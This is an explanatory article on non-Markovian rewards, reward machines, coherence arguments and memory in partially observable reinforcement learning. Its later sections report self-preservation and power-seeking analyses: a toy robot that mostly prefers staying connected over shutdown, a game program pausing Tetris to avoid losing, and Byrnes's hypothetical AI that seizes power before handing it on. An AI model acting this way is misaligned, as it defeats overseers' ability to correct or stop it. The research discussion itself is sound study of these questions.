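$$r(h \cdot c) = r(h' \cdot c) \text{ for every continuation } c \text{ that is possible from that state}$$

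Here $r(h \cdot c)$ is the reward at the end of the combined sequence. The classes of equivalent histories are the states of the smallest MDP that rewards the same behaviour as the original problem.

A smaller state would not work, because two histories from different classes would have to share a state, and some continuation would then have to earn two different rewards from that state. A larger state is unnecessary. Equivalent histories remain equivalent after the same next step, so the current class and the next step determine the next class.

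The memory an objective needs at a given environment state is the number of classes among the histories that end there. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) proves a matching limit for agents: a memory with $m$ possible values can divide the histories that end in one observation into at most $m$ classes. Once two histories have the same memory value and current observation, the agent cannot tell them apart later if both continue identically.

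The task with A, B and C needs at most three classes: A not yet visited, A visited, and finished. "Done" and "failed" can merge because neither leads to any further reward, although a designer may keep them apart to see which episodes succeeded. The layout can reduce the number further. If the only path to B runs through A, the record need not include visits to A.

An objective that rewards only the first arrival at a goal needs two classes, "not yet reached" and "already reached", so one bit of memory is enough.

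### When no fixed amount is enough

Now suppose an agent may visit A and B as often as it likes before pressing a button that ends the episode. It earns 1 if it has visited A and B equally often, and 0 otherwise. Let $d$ be the number of visits to A minus the number of visits to B.

Two histories can end in the same place, one with $d = 3$ and the other with $d = 5$. If the agent then visits B three more times and presses the button, it earns 1 after the first history and 0 after the second. The same argument applies to any two values of $d$, so each value needs its own class. A machine with $k$ nodes must use the same node for at least two of the $k + 1$ values from 0 to $k$, so it will give the wrong reward after one of them. Therefore, no finite reward machine can express the objective for episodes of unlimited length.

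The number of bits still grows slowly. If an episode has at most 1,000 visits, $d$ has at most 2,001 possible values, which fit in 11 bits. Recording the full order of the visits would take up to 1,000 bits.

The agent may also need less memory than computing the reward does. It can alternate between A and B and press the button after a visit to B, using only one bit to record where to go next. But if something sometimes moves the agent to A or B against its plan, the agent needs the count to restore the balance.

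Reward machines can express any pattern that a finite automaton can recognise. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends them to patterns that need unbounded memory by adding counters that can go up and down but not below zero. One counter is enough for the equal-visits task if the machine has one node for when A is ahead and another for when B is ahead.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines. A stack is a list that changes only at the top, where items are added and removed. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent must find treasure in a maze and leave by retracing its exact route. With four directions, there are more than a million possible sequences of ten moves, and the reward may depend on which one the agent took. But to choose its next move on the way out, the agent needs only the top item, which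 is the move to undo. Giving the policy only that item from the stack keeps the policy small, but the stack must still store the rest of the route.

### Objectives that depend on the total so far

For some objectives, the agent needs to remember how much reward it has already collected. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of reward, written as a pair. The agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then chooses between another (4, 0) and another (0, 4). Its utility is the smaller of its two totals, so it should choose the kind it didn't receive first.

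An agent that remembers its first reward chooses the other kind, finishes with (4, 4) and always gets a utility of 4. An agent that knows only that it has reached the second step makes the wrong choice half the time, which leaves it with (8, 0) or (0, 8) and a utility of 0. Its average utility is therefore 2, whether or not it chooses at random.

The result depends on applying the utility to each episode before averaging. If the designer instead applied it to the average totals, an agent without memory could reach a utility of 4 by tossing a coin at the second step, which would give averages of (4, 4).

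The usual solution is to add the running total to the state. Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent must then keep receiving rewards after training ends, which earlier work had overlooked. It needs them to update the total it acts on, whereas an ordinary agent with a fixed policy no longer needs rewards.

In a video game, the reward signal remains available. For a physical robot, it may come from motion-capture cameras, thermal cameras or other equipment that exists only in the laboratory. A simulator may also calculate rewards from internal variables that nobody can measure in the real world. Even where the equipment is available, it may fail, and the agent then can't follow its policy even though its other sensors still work.

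Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. This works less well when the rewards are random. In the example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), whichever one the agent had received, so the agent would again choose wrongly half the time.

The best plan can therefore depend on whether the agent can observe its rewards. In an extended version of the example, the agent can avoid the random first reward by taking a safe route that always gives a total of (3, 3). If it can observe its rewards, it should take the random route, for a utility of 4. If it cannot, the random route is worth 2 on average and the safe route is worth 3. An agent that learned with true rewards and then received predictions would wrongly take the random route. Vamplew and Foale recommend using the predicted rewards during training as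 well when the true ones will be unavailable later.

Some problems do not need a running total. For example, if rewards arrive only at the end of an episode, the total before then is always zero.

### When the past cancels out

An agent's attitude to risk can depend on what it has already earned. Suppose it must choose between a certain 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing, and its utility is the square root of its total. An agent that has earned nothing should take the certain 1, which gives a utility of 1, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.87. An agent that has already earned 9 should gamble, because the gamble's expected utility is 3.23 and the certain 1 gives only 3.16. An agent with this utility therefore needs to know its total to choose correctly.

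Exponential utility avoids this. It gives an uncertain total $X$ the value

$$U(X) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log E\big[e^{\lambda X}\big]$$

A negative $\lambda$ makes the agent cautious, a positive one makes it seek risk, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 the value approaches the ordinary average. If the agent has already earned $c$ and its future reward is $Z$, then

$$U(c + Z) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log\big(e^{\lambda c}\, E[e^{\lambda Z}]\big) = c + U(Z)$$

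Past earnings add the same amount, $c$, to the value of every option, so they cannot change which is best. With $\lambda = -1$, the gamble above is worth about 0.64 on top of past earnings, so the certain 1 is better however much the agent has earned.

This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a Markov reward cannot turn returns into an exponential function of themselves, because their theorem covers only a fixed discount factor. Exponential utility multiplies the value of everything after a reward $r$ by $e^{\lambda r}$, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow this kind of variable multiplier.

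Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, study undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps. They consider objectives that depend on the distribution of the total reward and vary continuously with it. They prove that, of these objectives, dynamic programming on the original state can exactly optimise only generalised means, which are the average and the exponential utilities, and objectives that rank distributions the same way as one of them.

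Dynamic programming starts from the last step and works backwards. It settles the best action in each state without using the rewards earned on the way there. Marthe and colleagues show that this imposes two requirements:

- **Independence.** The objective must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom of that name. For continuous objectives, this leaves only expected utilities.
- **Translation.** Adding the same amount to every possible total must not reverse a preference. Of the expected utilities, only the average and the exponential ones pass this test.

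The theorem holds even for algorithms that track the whole distribution of future rewards. With discounting, exponential utility no longer meets the requirement, because later rewards shrink relative to those already earned. Dynamic programming can still optimise exponential utility by adjusting the utility at each step, but the policy must then depend on the time as well as the state.

Adding the running total to the state gets around the theorem. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use a version called stock, which also works with discounting:

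$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ puts past rewards on the same scale as present ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 from the last step counts as about 1.11 now. A policy that uses only the state and the stock can then optimise many objectives that depend on the distribution of returns.

The designer can also change what the agent aims for, without retraining it, by choosing the starting stock, $c_0$. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and used the stock to specify which score it should reach.

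### Keeping the variance low

In the earlier example, an agent received 0 or 1 at random and then chose another 0 or 1, and penalising variance made the past matter. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) uses a version in which the agent can also stop immediately with nothing, and its objective is the highest average total with zero variance.

An agent with memory can always finish with a total of exactly 1. If an agent without memory continues, its total must vary, so it has to stop immediately and earn 0.

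Under this objective, the agent turns down a further 1 after receiving 1, because accepting it would make the total less predictable. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that an agent with unexpectedly large early gains may even seek losses.

The running total does not always contain everything a deterministic agent can use. Suppose an agent passes through one of two states at random, the first 20% of the time, and earns nothing in either. It then chooses between a reward of exactly 0 and a random reward with a mean and variance of 1. The variance of its total must be at most 0.5. Always choosing the random reward breaks this limit, and never choosing it gives an average of 0. Choosing it only after the first state gives an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.36, but the agent must remember which state it passed through, because its running total is 0 after both.

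The earlier state does not directly affect the reward. The agent uses it only as a source of randomness, so an agent that can choose at random does not need to remember it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that such an agent can do as well with the current state, the time and the running total of reward as it could with the full history.

Finding the best policy can still be difficult. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether any policy meets given targets for the mean and variance is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Adding the running total or even the full history to the state does not remove this difficulty.

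### The cost of a larger state

Each extra distinction spreads the agent's experience more thinly. The office grid in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* has 12 × 9 = 108 cells. Adding a four-node reward machine gives 432 pairs of cell and node, while adding ten independent yes-or-no records instead would give 110,592 combinations of cell and records. A learner that spread a million steps evenly would visit each cell about 9,260 times without the records, but each combination of cell and records only about nine times.

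A learner that treats every combination separately must relearn much of the same task for each one. Some algorithms reduce this repetition by using the machine's rules, which give the next node and reward for every possible current node. The agent can then use one real move to update its estimates for every node.

Building the smallest state can take a lot of computation. In the worst case, the size of Brafman and colleagues' automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the logical formula that describes the behaviour, although they report that automata are usually manageable in practice. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* offers a compromise that creates records only as a search reaches them. The resulting state may not be the smallest, but the planner avoids examining parts of the problem that it doesn't need.

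### Learning the machine from experience

The designer may not know the right machine in advance. Rens and colleagues have the agent learn it by experiment, using an algorithm called L\*. The agent already knows how the environment changes but not how the rewards depend on the past. In their example, the agent can get a treasure map, buy equipment or hire a guide, collect the treasure and sell it to a jeweller. The treasure is worth more if the agent has already taken the right steps.

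The agent tries particular sequences of events and notes the rewards. Once it has enough results, it builds a candidate machine, plans with it, and acts on the plan until a reward contradicts the machine, then returns to experimenting. A human expert can also supply a value that the agent should be able to achieve. If the candidate machine predicts less than this, the agent acts at random until it finds a mistake in the machine. Rens and colleagues prove that, if the expert's value is achievable, the agent will eventually learn a machine whose best plan has a predicted value at least that high. The method assumes that the agent can always return to the start.

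Rens and colleagues also give the agent a list of events to look for. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, do without this list. Their method looks for cases where the same state, action and next state produced different rewards. It then searches for the smallest machine that explains all of these cases, starting with two nodes and adding another whenever the search fails.

The method learned to perform optimally on four tasks in the office grid, but the total time it spent searching for machines rose from about 0.1 seconds for delivering coffee and 0.6 seconds for delivering mail to about 4,200 seconds for delivering both and 12,000 seconds for visiting four rooms in order.

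When the task was to deliver both coffee and mail, the learned machine sometimes had fewer nodes than the true one. The agent could collect them in either order, but it sometimes settled on one order and never learned the stages of the other. The machine was adequate for what the agent did but did not describe the whole objective.

Hyde and Santos's method learned much faster when the agent received rewards along the way. In a cooking task, it took about 4 seconds with these intermediate rewards and 1,100 seconds when the agent received the same total only at the end. When the task also included washing up, the method took about 154 seconds with intermediate rewards and had found no stable solution after 100,000 seconds without them. The earlier rewards helped the method distinguish histories that would otherwise have looked the same until the end.

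Noise is another difficulty because a learner can mistake random variation for a meaningful difference between histories. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, handle noisy rewards with machines whose rewards can be random. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* addresses sensors that sometimes miss events or report false ones. Its agent keeps a probability for each node instead of assuming it knows the current one. The agent performed about as well as agents with handmade machines, and better than one that used a recurrent neural network to summarise its history.

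## Preferences over states and preferences over whole histories

If an agent's state records too little, some objectives can't be expressed, and adding records of the past often fixes this. But if the state records everything, every possible behaviour is the best way to achieve some objective, so knowing that an agent "wants" something no longer lets us predict what it will do.

### A utility function for any behaviour

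Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this problem to criticise a common argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, agents that violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms lose things they value, so highly capable agents will obey the axioms and act as if they were maximising expected utility. Many people concluded that such agents would pursue goals in the world, perhaps dangerously.

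Shah's reply rests on a simple construction. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, however pointless, and let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ the next action:

$$U(h, a) = 1 \text{ if } \pi \text{ takes } a \text{ after } h, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ receives 1 at every step, and any agent that departs from it receives less. This is the trick that let Alice make any one memoryless policy optimal, extended to full histories. If a policy chooses at random, $U$ can assign 1 to every action it might choose.

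The construction needs a small correction if the agent can end the episode early. Suppose $\pi$ stops at step 3 of a possible ten. An agent that follows $\pi$ scores 3, but one that continues past step 3 and otherwise follows $\pi$ scores 9. To prevent this, $U$ should add 1 for an action only if that action and all earlier ones match $\pi$. The agent that continues then scores 2.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's reasoning with the example of a creature that merely twitches on the ground. In outline:

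1. Any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, because some utility function ranks that behaviour highest.
2. Knowing that a creature maximises expected utility therefore implies nothing about what it will do.
3. Some behaviour, such as twitching or always taking the option labelled "A", is not goal-directed in the ordinary sense, so maximising expected utility does not imply goal-directedness.
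4. Not all behaviour is dangerous, so the axioms alone do not imply danger either.

The construction proves the first step. The argument does not rule out other reasons to expect goal-directed AI, such as how people build and train it.

### Paying to travel in a circle

The usual example of incoherence is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives a version from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) describes a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco.

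Suppose the traveller could always have stayed put. Let $V(F)$, $V(J)$ and $V(B)$ be the dollar values of being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, including the value of whatever the traveller does next. Each trip implies that the destination is worth at least $50 more than the starting point:

$$V(J) \geq V(F) + 50, \qquad V(B) \geq V(J) + 50, \qquad V(F) \geq V(B) + 50$$

Adding these together gives $0 \geq 150$, so no fixed values for the three cities can explain the trips.

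The contradiction disappears if the traveller values whole journeys. Someone who thinks a round trip is worth $200 gains $50 from each circuit. Grace makes the same point about a person who flies to Paris and back. The airline has not exploited this person, who may have wanted to visit Paris and then come home.

Ngo distinguishes two readings of coherent behaviour:

- **Over states.** An outcome is a snapshot of the world at one moment. Behaviour is coherent if the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where the utility of a state is a fixed value for that state plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. The past matters only as information about the present and future.
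- **Over trajectories.** An outcome is the entire course of the universe from beginning to end. No set of observed choices can be incoherent, because some utility function gives the highest value to exactly the trajectories that contain those choices.

The axioms apply to either kind of outcome, so they don't determine which reading to use. Anyone who offers the circular traveller as an example of irrationality must be assuming preferences over states. Ngo later added a note doubting that these two definitions are useful, but still endorsed the broad argument.

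### When two situations count as the same

Interpreting preferences as being only over states excludes some reasonable aims. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. There may be no single moment when the world contains enough information to show whether this has happened. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo also thinks people who follow moral rules or try to be virtuous care more about trajectories than about states.

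State augmentation can represent the author's preference that the book be read every year. A designer could add one bit that stays at 1 as long as someone has read the book in every completed year, and another that records whether anyone has read it this year.

The same method can make the circular traveller coherent. If the state records whether the traveller has completed a loop, San Francisco after the loop becomes a new state, $F'$. The last inequality is now $V(F') \geq V(B) + 50$, and the three together imply only that $V(F') \geq V(F) + 150$, which could be true if the traveller values having made the trip.

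One could keep adding such distinctions indefinitely. Ngo points out that the traveller comes back slightly older and with new memories, and so never returns to exactly the same state. If all these differences count, every choice is between new outcomes, and preferences over states permit as much behaviour as preferences over trajectories.

In everyday life, people ignore most of these details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we usually call that inconsistent, even though by the second offer they remember having refused the first. The axioms don't require an agent to ignore the same details that we do.

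An agent might leave a good place to inspect a worse one and then return with useful information. If the description of the agent's state omits its memory, the trip looks like a pointless loop. Ngo therefore includes memories in the state when discussing coherence.

### Goals about the final state

*A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) fixes the outcomes in advance by considering a deterministic MDP in which only the state at a final time $T$ has value. Some policies are then optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal.

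Suppose an agent can move for free between any two of the three cities, or stay where it is, at every step. If its policy is to always stay put, then at the last step an agent in San Francisco could move elsewhere but does not, so San Francisco must be at least as good as the other two. The same reasoning applies in San Jose and Berkeley, so all three must have equal value. A policy of always moving to the next city on the circle also requires equal values, because at the last step the agent chooses each city from one of the others.

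A single journey would not have shown this. A traveller who goes around the circle once and stops in San Francisco may want to finish there, since the detour was free. To find the inconsistency, an observer must know what the policy would do from other cities.

The theorem depends on giving earlier steps no reward of their own. If we could choose those rewards freely, we could reward whatever the policy does at each step, as Shah's construction does. Coherence therefore restricts behaviour mainly when an agent acts now to influence something much later.

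The post extends the result to approximately optimal policies, but not to agents that cannot observe the current state. The proof fails in a POMDP, where an agent may also have reason to store information in the environment.

### When different goals favour staying in control

Many worries about advanced AI rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as survival and resources. Whether utility functions tend to produce this convergence depends on what they assign value to.

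A robot with a lamp presses button $a$ or $b$ at each of three steps. At step 1, $a$ permanently disconnects the lamp and $b$ keeps it connected. At steps 2 and 3, $a$ turns a connected lamp red and $b$ turns it green, while a disconnected lamp stays dark. Disconnection represents shutdown, since the robot's later actions no longer affect anything it can see.

Now take as many different utility values as there are outcomes, and assign them to the outcomes in every possible order:

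| What the utility depends on | Outcomes after disconnecting | Outcomes after staying connected | Share of assignments that favour staying connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colour of the lamp | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Sequence of colours | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Sequence of buttons and colours | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With colour sequences, for example, there are five outcomes: one dark sequence and four combinations of red and green. Each outcome is best in one fifth of the assignments. The four combinations of red and green require a connected lamp, so staying connected is best in four fifths of the assignments.

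In the last row, the robot's button presses count as part of the outcome even when they do nothing. Pressing $a$ twice in the dark is a different history from pressing $a$ and then $b$. A utility function chosen without further restriction is as likely to favour one of these histories as a history with a working lamp, so the robot has no general tendency to stay connected, and its best behaviour will usually look random.

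The difference grows with the number of steps. If the robot has ten steps after the first, there are 1,024 colour sequences with a connected lamp and still only one without, so about 99.9% of assignments favour staying connected. The share remains two thirds when preferences are over the final colour, and one half when they are over full histories of buttons and colours.

Staying connected is useful in the first two rows because disconnection causes many sequences of actions to end in the same final state. This advantage disappears if the final state includes a complete record of the actions. Each sequence would then lead to a different final state, so even a utility function over final states would favour staying connected in only half of the assignments.

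These calculations assume that the robot acts optimally in a deterministic environment that it understands, and that every assignment of utilities counts equally. Real designers do not choose objectives at random, and training may produce an agent that is not optimal for the reward it received. In a random environment, the split in the last row need not be exactly even. Still, the example shows that we can't estimate how likely an agent is to seek survival just from knowing that its preferences are coherent. We also have to specify what those preferences are about.

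### Pressure to become coherent

Grace agrees with Shah that coherence does not logically rule out any behaviour, but disputes the second step of the argument because coherence could still make some behaviour more likely. Also, an observer can invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, but the agent may not have those preferences.

In one of Grace's examples, an AI assistant arranges a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes.

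Suppose the assistant's decisions come from preferences for a membership, a better membership and more money, which it weighs differently each time. It has then wasted a dollar a week by its own standards, even though an observer could suppose that it values this exact sequence of purchases. If it can notice the waste and change its preferences, it has a reason to do so, and its behaviour will probably change as a result.

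Grace also compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple is more likely to drive away once they settle the argument.

Grace suggests that when an agent resolves a conflict among its preferences, its new preferences will usually be close to its old ones. If it was inconsistent about whether a red ball was worth ten or fifteen blue ones, it might settle on twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. It will also pursue its remaining aims more effectively, because it wastes less effort working against itself. Grace presents these as plausible hypotheses, not as consequences of the axioms.

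AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets out roughly the conditions under which an agent would correct its inconsistent preferences without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to matter. The agent must also treat those losses as a reason to change. It could instead conclude that losing money is good, since each trade that led to the loss seemed good.

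The strength of this pressure is unknown. Grace notes that humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a well-known problem about gambles, despite hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. A creature with no real preferences may feel no pressure, and one that consistently values red balls more highly on Tuesdays would feel none either. Its owner might still want to change it if it paid $15 on a Tuesday for a ball the owner would not buy for $13.

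Grace adds an assumption about what happens inside the agent. If its decisions already come from preferences about money or gym memberships, those preferences determine which outcomes matter, and an observer is no longer free to choose which ones do. *A simple toy coherence theorem* instead treats coherence as a property of an agent's choices and assumes that only final states have value.

### Simpler explanations

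Another reply is that some utility functions are too complicated to be useful explanations. Suppose an agent receives one of two observations at each of ten steps and then chooses between two actions. It could encounter 2,046 different observation histories, so there are $2^{2046}$ deterministic policies. The only way to describe most of these is to list an action for each history. For an agent with many more steps and observations, such a list could not fit in any physical memory.

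The agent's state further limits which policies it can follow. A memoryless agent in this example has only four deterministic policies, because it must always respond the same way to the same observation. Shah's construction supplies a utility function for each of the four, but it cannot make the agent follow any other deterministic policy.

We can judge whether a goal is a good explanation of an agent's behaviour by comparing the lengths of two programs that predict that behaviour. One describes the behaviour directly. The other contains a goal and computes how to achieve it. For a creature that only twitches, a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world and looks up which twitch the utility function rewards. For a strong chess player, "it is trying to win" is a much shorter explanation than a list of moves for every position, and it applies to positions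 the player has never seen.

The choice of programming language affects the comparison, but only by at most a fixed number of extra instructions for translating between languages. A more serious limitation is that simple goals need not be about the future. In the lamp example, "press $a$ at step 2" is about as simple as "finish with a green lamp", but only the second requires the robot to stay connected. Preferring simple explanations therefore makes behaviour easier to predict, but it does not show that the agent will seek survival.

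### Training on outcomes

A third reply is that training may determine what an agent's preferences are about. If a reward depends on how much money an agent has at the end, an agent that pays $150 to travel in circles will score worse than one that stays put. Training will tend to remove the habit, even though it maximizes some utility function over histories.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops a version of this view in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He asks how an AI system could run an innovative company for years or develop new scientific theories. Choosing actions at random would not work, and Byrnes sees only two workable explanations. Either the system searches for actions that bring about the future it wants, or it imitates people who already know what to do.

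Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms act on preferences over states. Byrnes argues that they are ruthless by default because they search for any available means of achieving their objective. For instance, one game-playing program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. This satisfied a goal about states ("the game is not lost"), although the program's designers presumably wanted it to keep playing.

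Byrnes thinks today's language models get most of their ability from imitation, so he does not expect them to be ruthless by default. But he thinks superintelligent AI would need to make discoveries far beyond its human training data, and so would have to rely on pursuing outcomes. In the comments on the post, a reader objected that a system that imitated people well enough should also imitate their ability to invent things. Byrnes replied that current models cannot reproduce the way people keep learning over long periods.

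*Foom and doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes preferences about the world after a course of action from preferences that can also depend on what happens along the way. Byrnes strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some preferences of the first kind, but believes it could have both kinds.

The difference matters for human control. Byrnes gives an example in the comments of an AI system that wants a particular person to end up with power. It might lock that person up somewhere safe, take power for itself, and hand it over later. A system that wanted the person to retain power throughout would have no reason to do this.

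One argument against such mixed preferences is that training selects the models that get the most reward, and those will be the models that pursue only reward. Byrnes takes this seriously for the usual kind of reinforcement learning but thinks the outcome depends on the type of reward. In Byrnes's account, the human brain uses a different type to produce compassion and respect for social norms. Byrnes believes a similar method probably exists for AI, but nobody has worked it out yet.

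Another objection, from a reader of *Foom and doom 2*, was that an AI that wants to avoid committing murder itself might still build a successor without that preference, whereas an AI that wants more people to survive would want its successor to share the goal. Byrnes answered that some preferences about the course of events would also carry over to a successor. For example, an AI that wants humans to remain in control at all times would have reason to build a successor that wants the same.

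Byrnes's argument adds an empirical claim about how highly capable systems will get their abilities. If the claim is correct, we have a reason to expect these systems to have preferences about future outcomes, whereas the axioms alone give us no such reason. We still can't predict exactly which outcomes an agent will value, because a reward can only distinguish between events that it measures. Agents with different preferences may therefore earn the same reward during training and behave differently afterwards.

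### What makes a claim about wants predictive

Suppose we see someone take a train from San Francisco to San Jose on Thursday. We could explain this by saying that they want to be in San Jose on Friday, or that they want exactly the sequence of events we observed.

Suppose the trains stop running the next week. If the traveller has the same goal again and can afford the fare, the first explanation predicts that they will take a bus or a taxi, while the second predicts nothing, because we can assign any utility to histories in which the trains are cancelled.

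To make a prediction, we need to limit the possible explanations before seeing what the traveller does. One way is to fix the set of outcomes, for example by counting only the traveller's location on Friday and the money spent. Another is to allow preferences over whole histories but penalise complicated preferences, so that a separate rule for each cancelled train counts against an explanation. In either case, we must also assume that the preference stays the same across situations. Otherwise, we could explain a traveller staying at home by saying they had acquired a new goal.

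## Acting from a limited window of observations

A designer may write a suitable reward and still get an agent that can't earn it, because the agent acts on less information than the designer has. How much the agent loses depends on what its agent state keeps from the history. The belief state keeps everything about the environment that can help, so it is a good standard of comparison.

### The belief state

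The belief state $b_t$ gives each environment state $s$ its probability, given the history so far. The agent does not need to store the history to keep this up to date. It predicts how the environment has changed since the last step, then corrects the prediction using the new observation:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{P(o_{t+1} \mid s')\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{s''} P(o_{t+1} \mid s'')\sum_s P(s'' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}$$

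The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a care robot needs to know whether a patient is in the kitchen or the bedroom. The patient changes rooms with probability 0.1 at each step, and the robot's sensor gives the right room 80% of the time. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each room, and a reading of "kitchen" raises the kitchen to 0.8. By the next step the patient may have moved, so the prediction is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. A second reading of "kitchen" raises this to

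$$\frac{0.74 \times 0.8}{0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2} \approx 0.92$$

The robot can now discard both readings and keep only the number 0.92.

Nothing is lost by doing so, for two reasons. The belief gives the expected reward of every action:

$$E[r_t \mid h_t, a] = \sum_s b_t(s)\, r(s, a)$$

The belief also gives the probability of every next observation, and the old belief, the action and that observation determine the next belief. The beliefs are therefore the states of their own MDP, and an MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Sinha and Mahajan call any agent state with these two properties an information state.

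The argument assumes that the reward depends only on the environment state and action. If the coffee robot's environment state leaves out whether someone has asked for coffee, a belief about that state leaves it out too. The robot would need a belief about the augmented state.

### Why agents keep something smaller

Sinha and Mahajan give two reasons why real agents rarely use the belief state. Updating it takes a lot of computation, which is a problem for the small processors in many robots. The update also requires the transition and observation probabilities, which an agent doesn't have while it is still learning how its environment works. Sinha and Mahajan therefore study agents with an update rule that needs no model of the environment. An observation window is the simplest example.

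A window is generally not an information state, but an agent may lose little by acting from one if old observations soon stop mattering. In the patient example, each step without a new reading multiplies the influence of an old belief by 0.8, so only about 1% of it remains after 20 steps. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) describes earlier results showing that acting from a window can work nearly as well as acting from the full history, even if the window approximates the belief badly for some unusual sequences of observations.

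A limited window of observations works less well when the useful information is old or spread thinly over many steps. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) constructs a task in which an agent repeatedly guesses a hidden label, 0 or 1, from noisy readings. The environment draws a new label from time to time, and the agent can see how many readings have come since the last draw. The best guess depends only on how many of those readings were 1.

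With at most seven readings per label, an agent can store the number of 1s in three bits and guess the label as well as possible. Another agent might use its three bits to store the three previous readings. It then cannot distinguish the sequence 0000001 from 1110001, because the current reading and the three before it are the same in both. The best guess is 0 after the first sequence, which contains one 1, and 1 after the second, which contains four.

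Kutay and colleagues also compared memory designs on 11 standard test problems. On the "shuttle" problem, an agent with eight well-chosen memory values scored 32.94 on average, the same as an agent with the full belief state. An agent that used the same amount of memory to store a window of observations scored 0. But a window sometimes works nearly as well as the full belief state. On a small problem with two goals on a line, the agent with a window scored 0.46 and the agent with the full belief state scored 0.47.

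No design can make up for too little memory. In another example from Kutay and colleagues, a position moves at random around a ring, and the agent earns 1 at each step for naming it correctly. The agent sometimes observes the position and otherwise observes only the latest displacement. Suppose the ring has eight positions, the agent sees the position 10% of the time, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Three bits of memory are enough to track the position and earn the maximum return of 10. With two bits, the agent can be right only half the time on steps that show just the displacement, and its best possible return is 5.95. If it only had to say whether the position was odd or even, one bit would be enough.

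### A cue at the start of a corridor

The T-maze, which Bakker introduced in 2001, is a standard test of memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a version with two equally likely corridors. The reward is up at the end of one corridor and down at the end of the other. A cue in the first cell shows which corridor the agent is in, but the corridors look the same after that cell.

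Let the junction be $L$ steps from the first cell, and let the agent state contain the last $k$ observations. The agent can only walk forward until it reaches the junction, so it has made $L + 1$ observations when it arrives. Its window still contains the cue if $k \geq L + 1$. In a ten-step corridor, the agent needs a window of at least 11 observations.

While the cue is in the window, the agent can always turn the right way. Once the cue has gone, the window looks the same in both corridors. If the agent turns up with probability $p$, its chance of success is

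$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. Losing one observation has reduced its best success rate from 1 to 1/2.

The agent's objective also becomes harder to identify. The objective could be to turn where the cue pointed, to turn the opposite way, or to turn either way. If the agent can also stop at the junction and earn nothing, and $q$ is the probability that it turns, its expected reward is $q/2$ on each of the first two objectives and $q$ on the third. All three therefore rank its policies in the same order. Training on any of them favours the same policies, and nobody watching the agent in this corridor could tell which one the designer had used.

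If wanting something means having an objective that affects one's actions, the agent does not want to follow the cue in this corridor. In a shorter corridor, where the window still contains the cue when the agent reaches the junction, the same agent might follow it every time.

An agent that can choose what to keep needs only one bit, however long the corridor is, because it can store the cue at the first cell and leave it unchanged until the junction. A window that includes past actions can sometimes preserve the cue too. If the agent could walk in two different ways, it could pick one according to the cue and keep repeating its last action after the cue had left the window.

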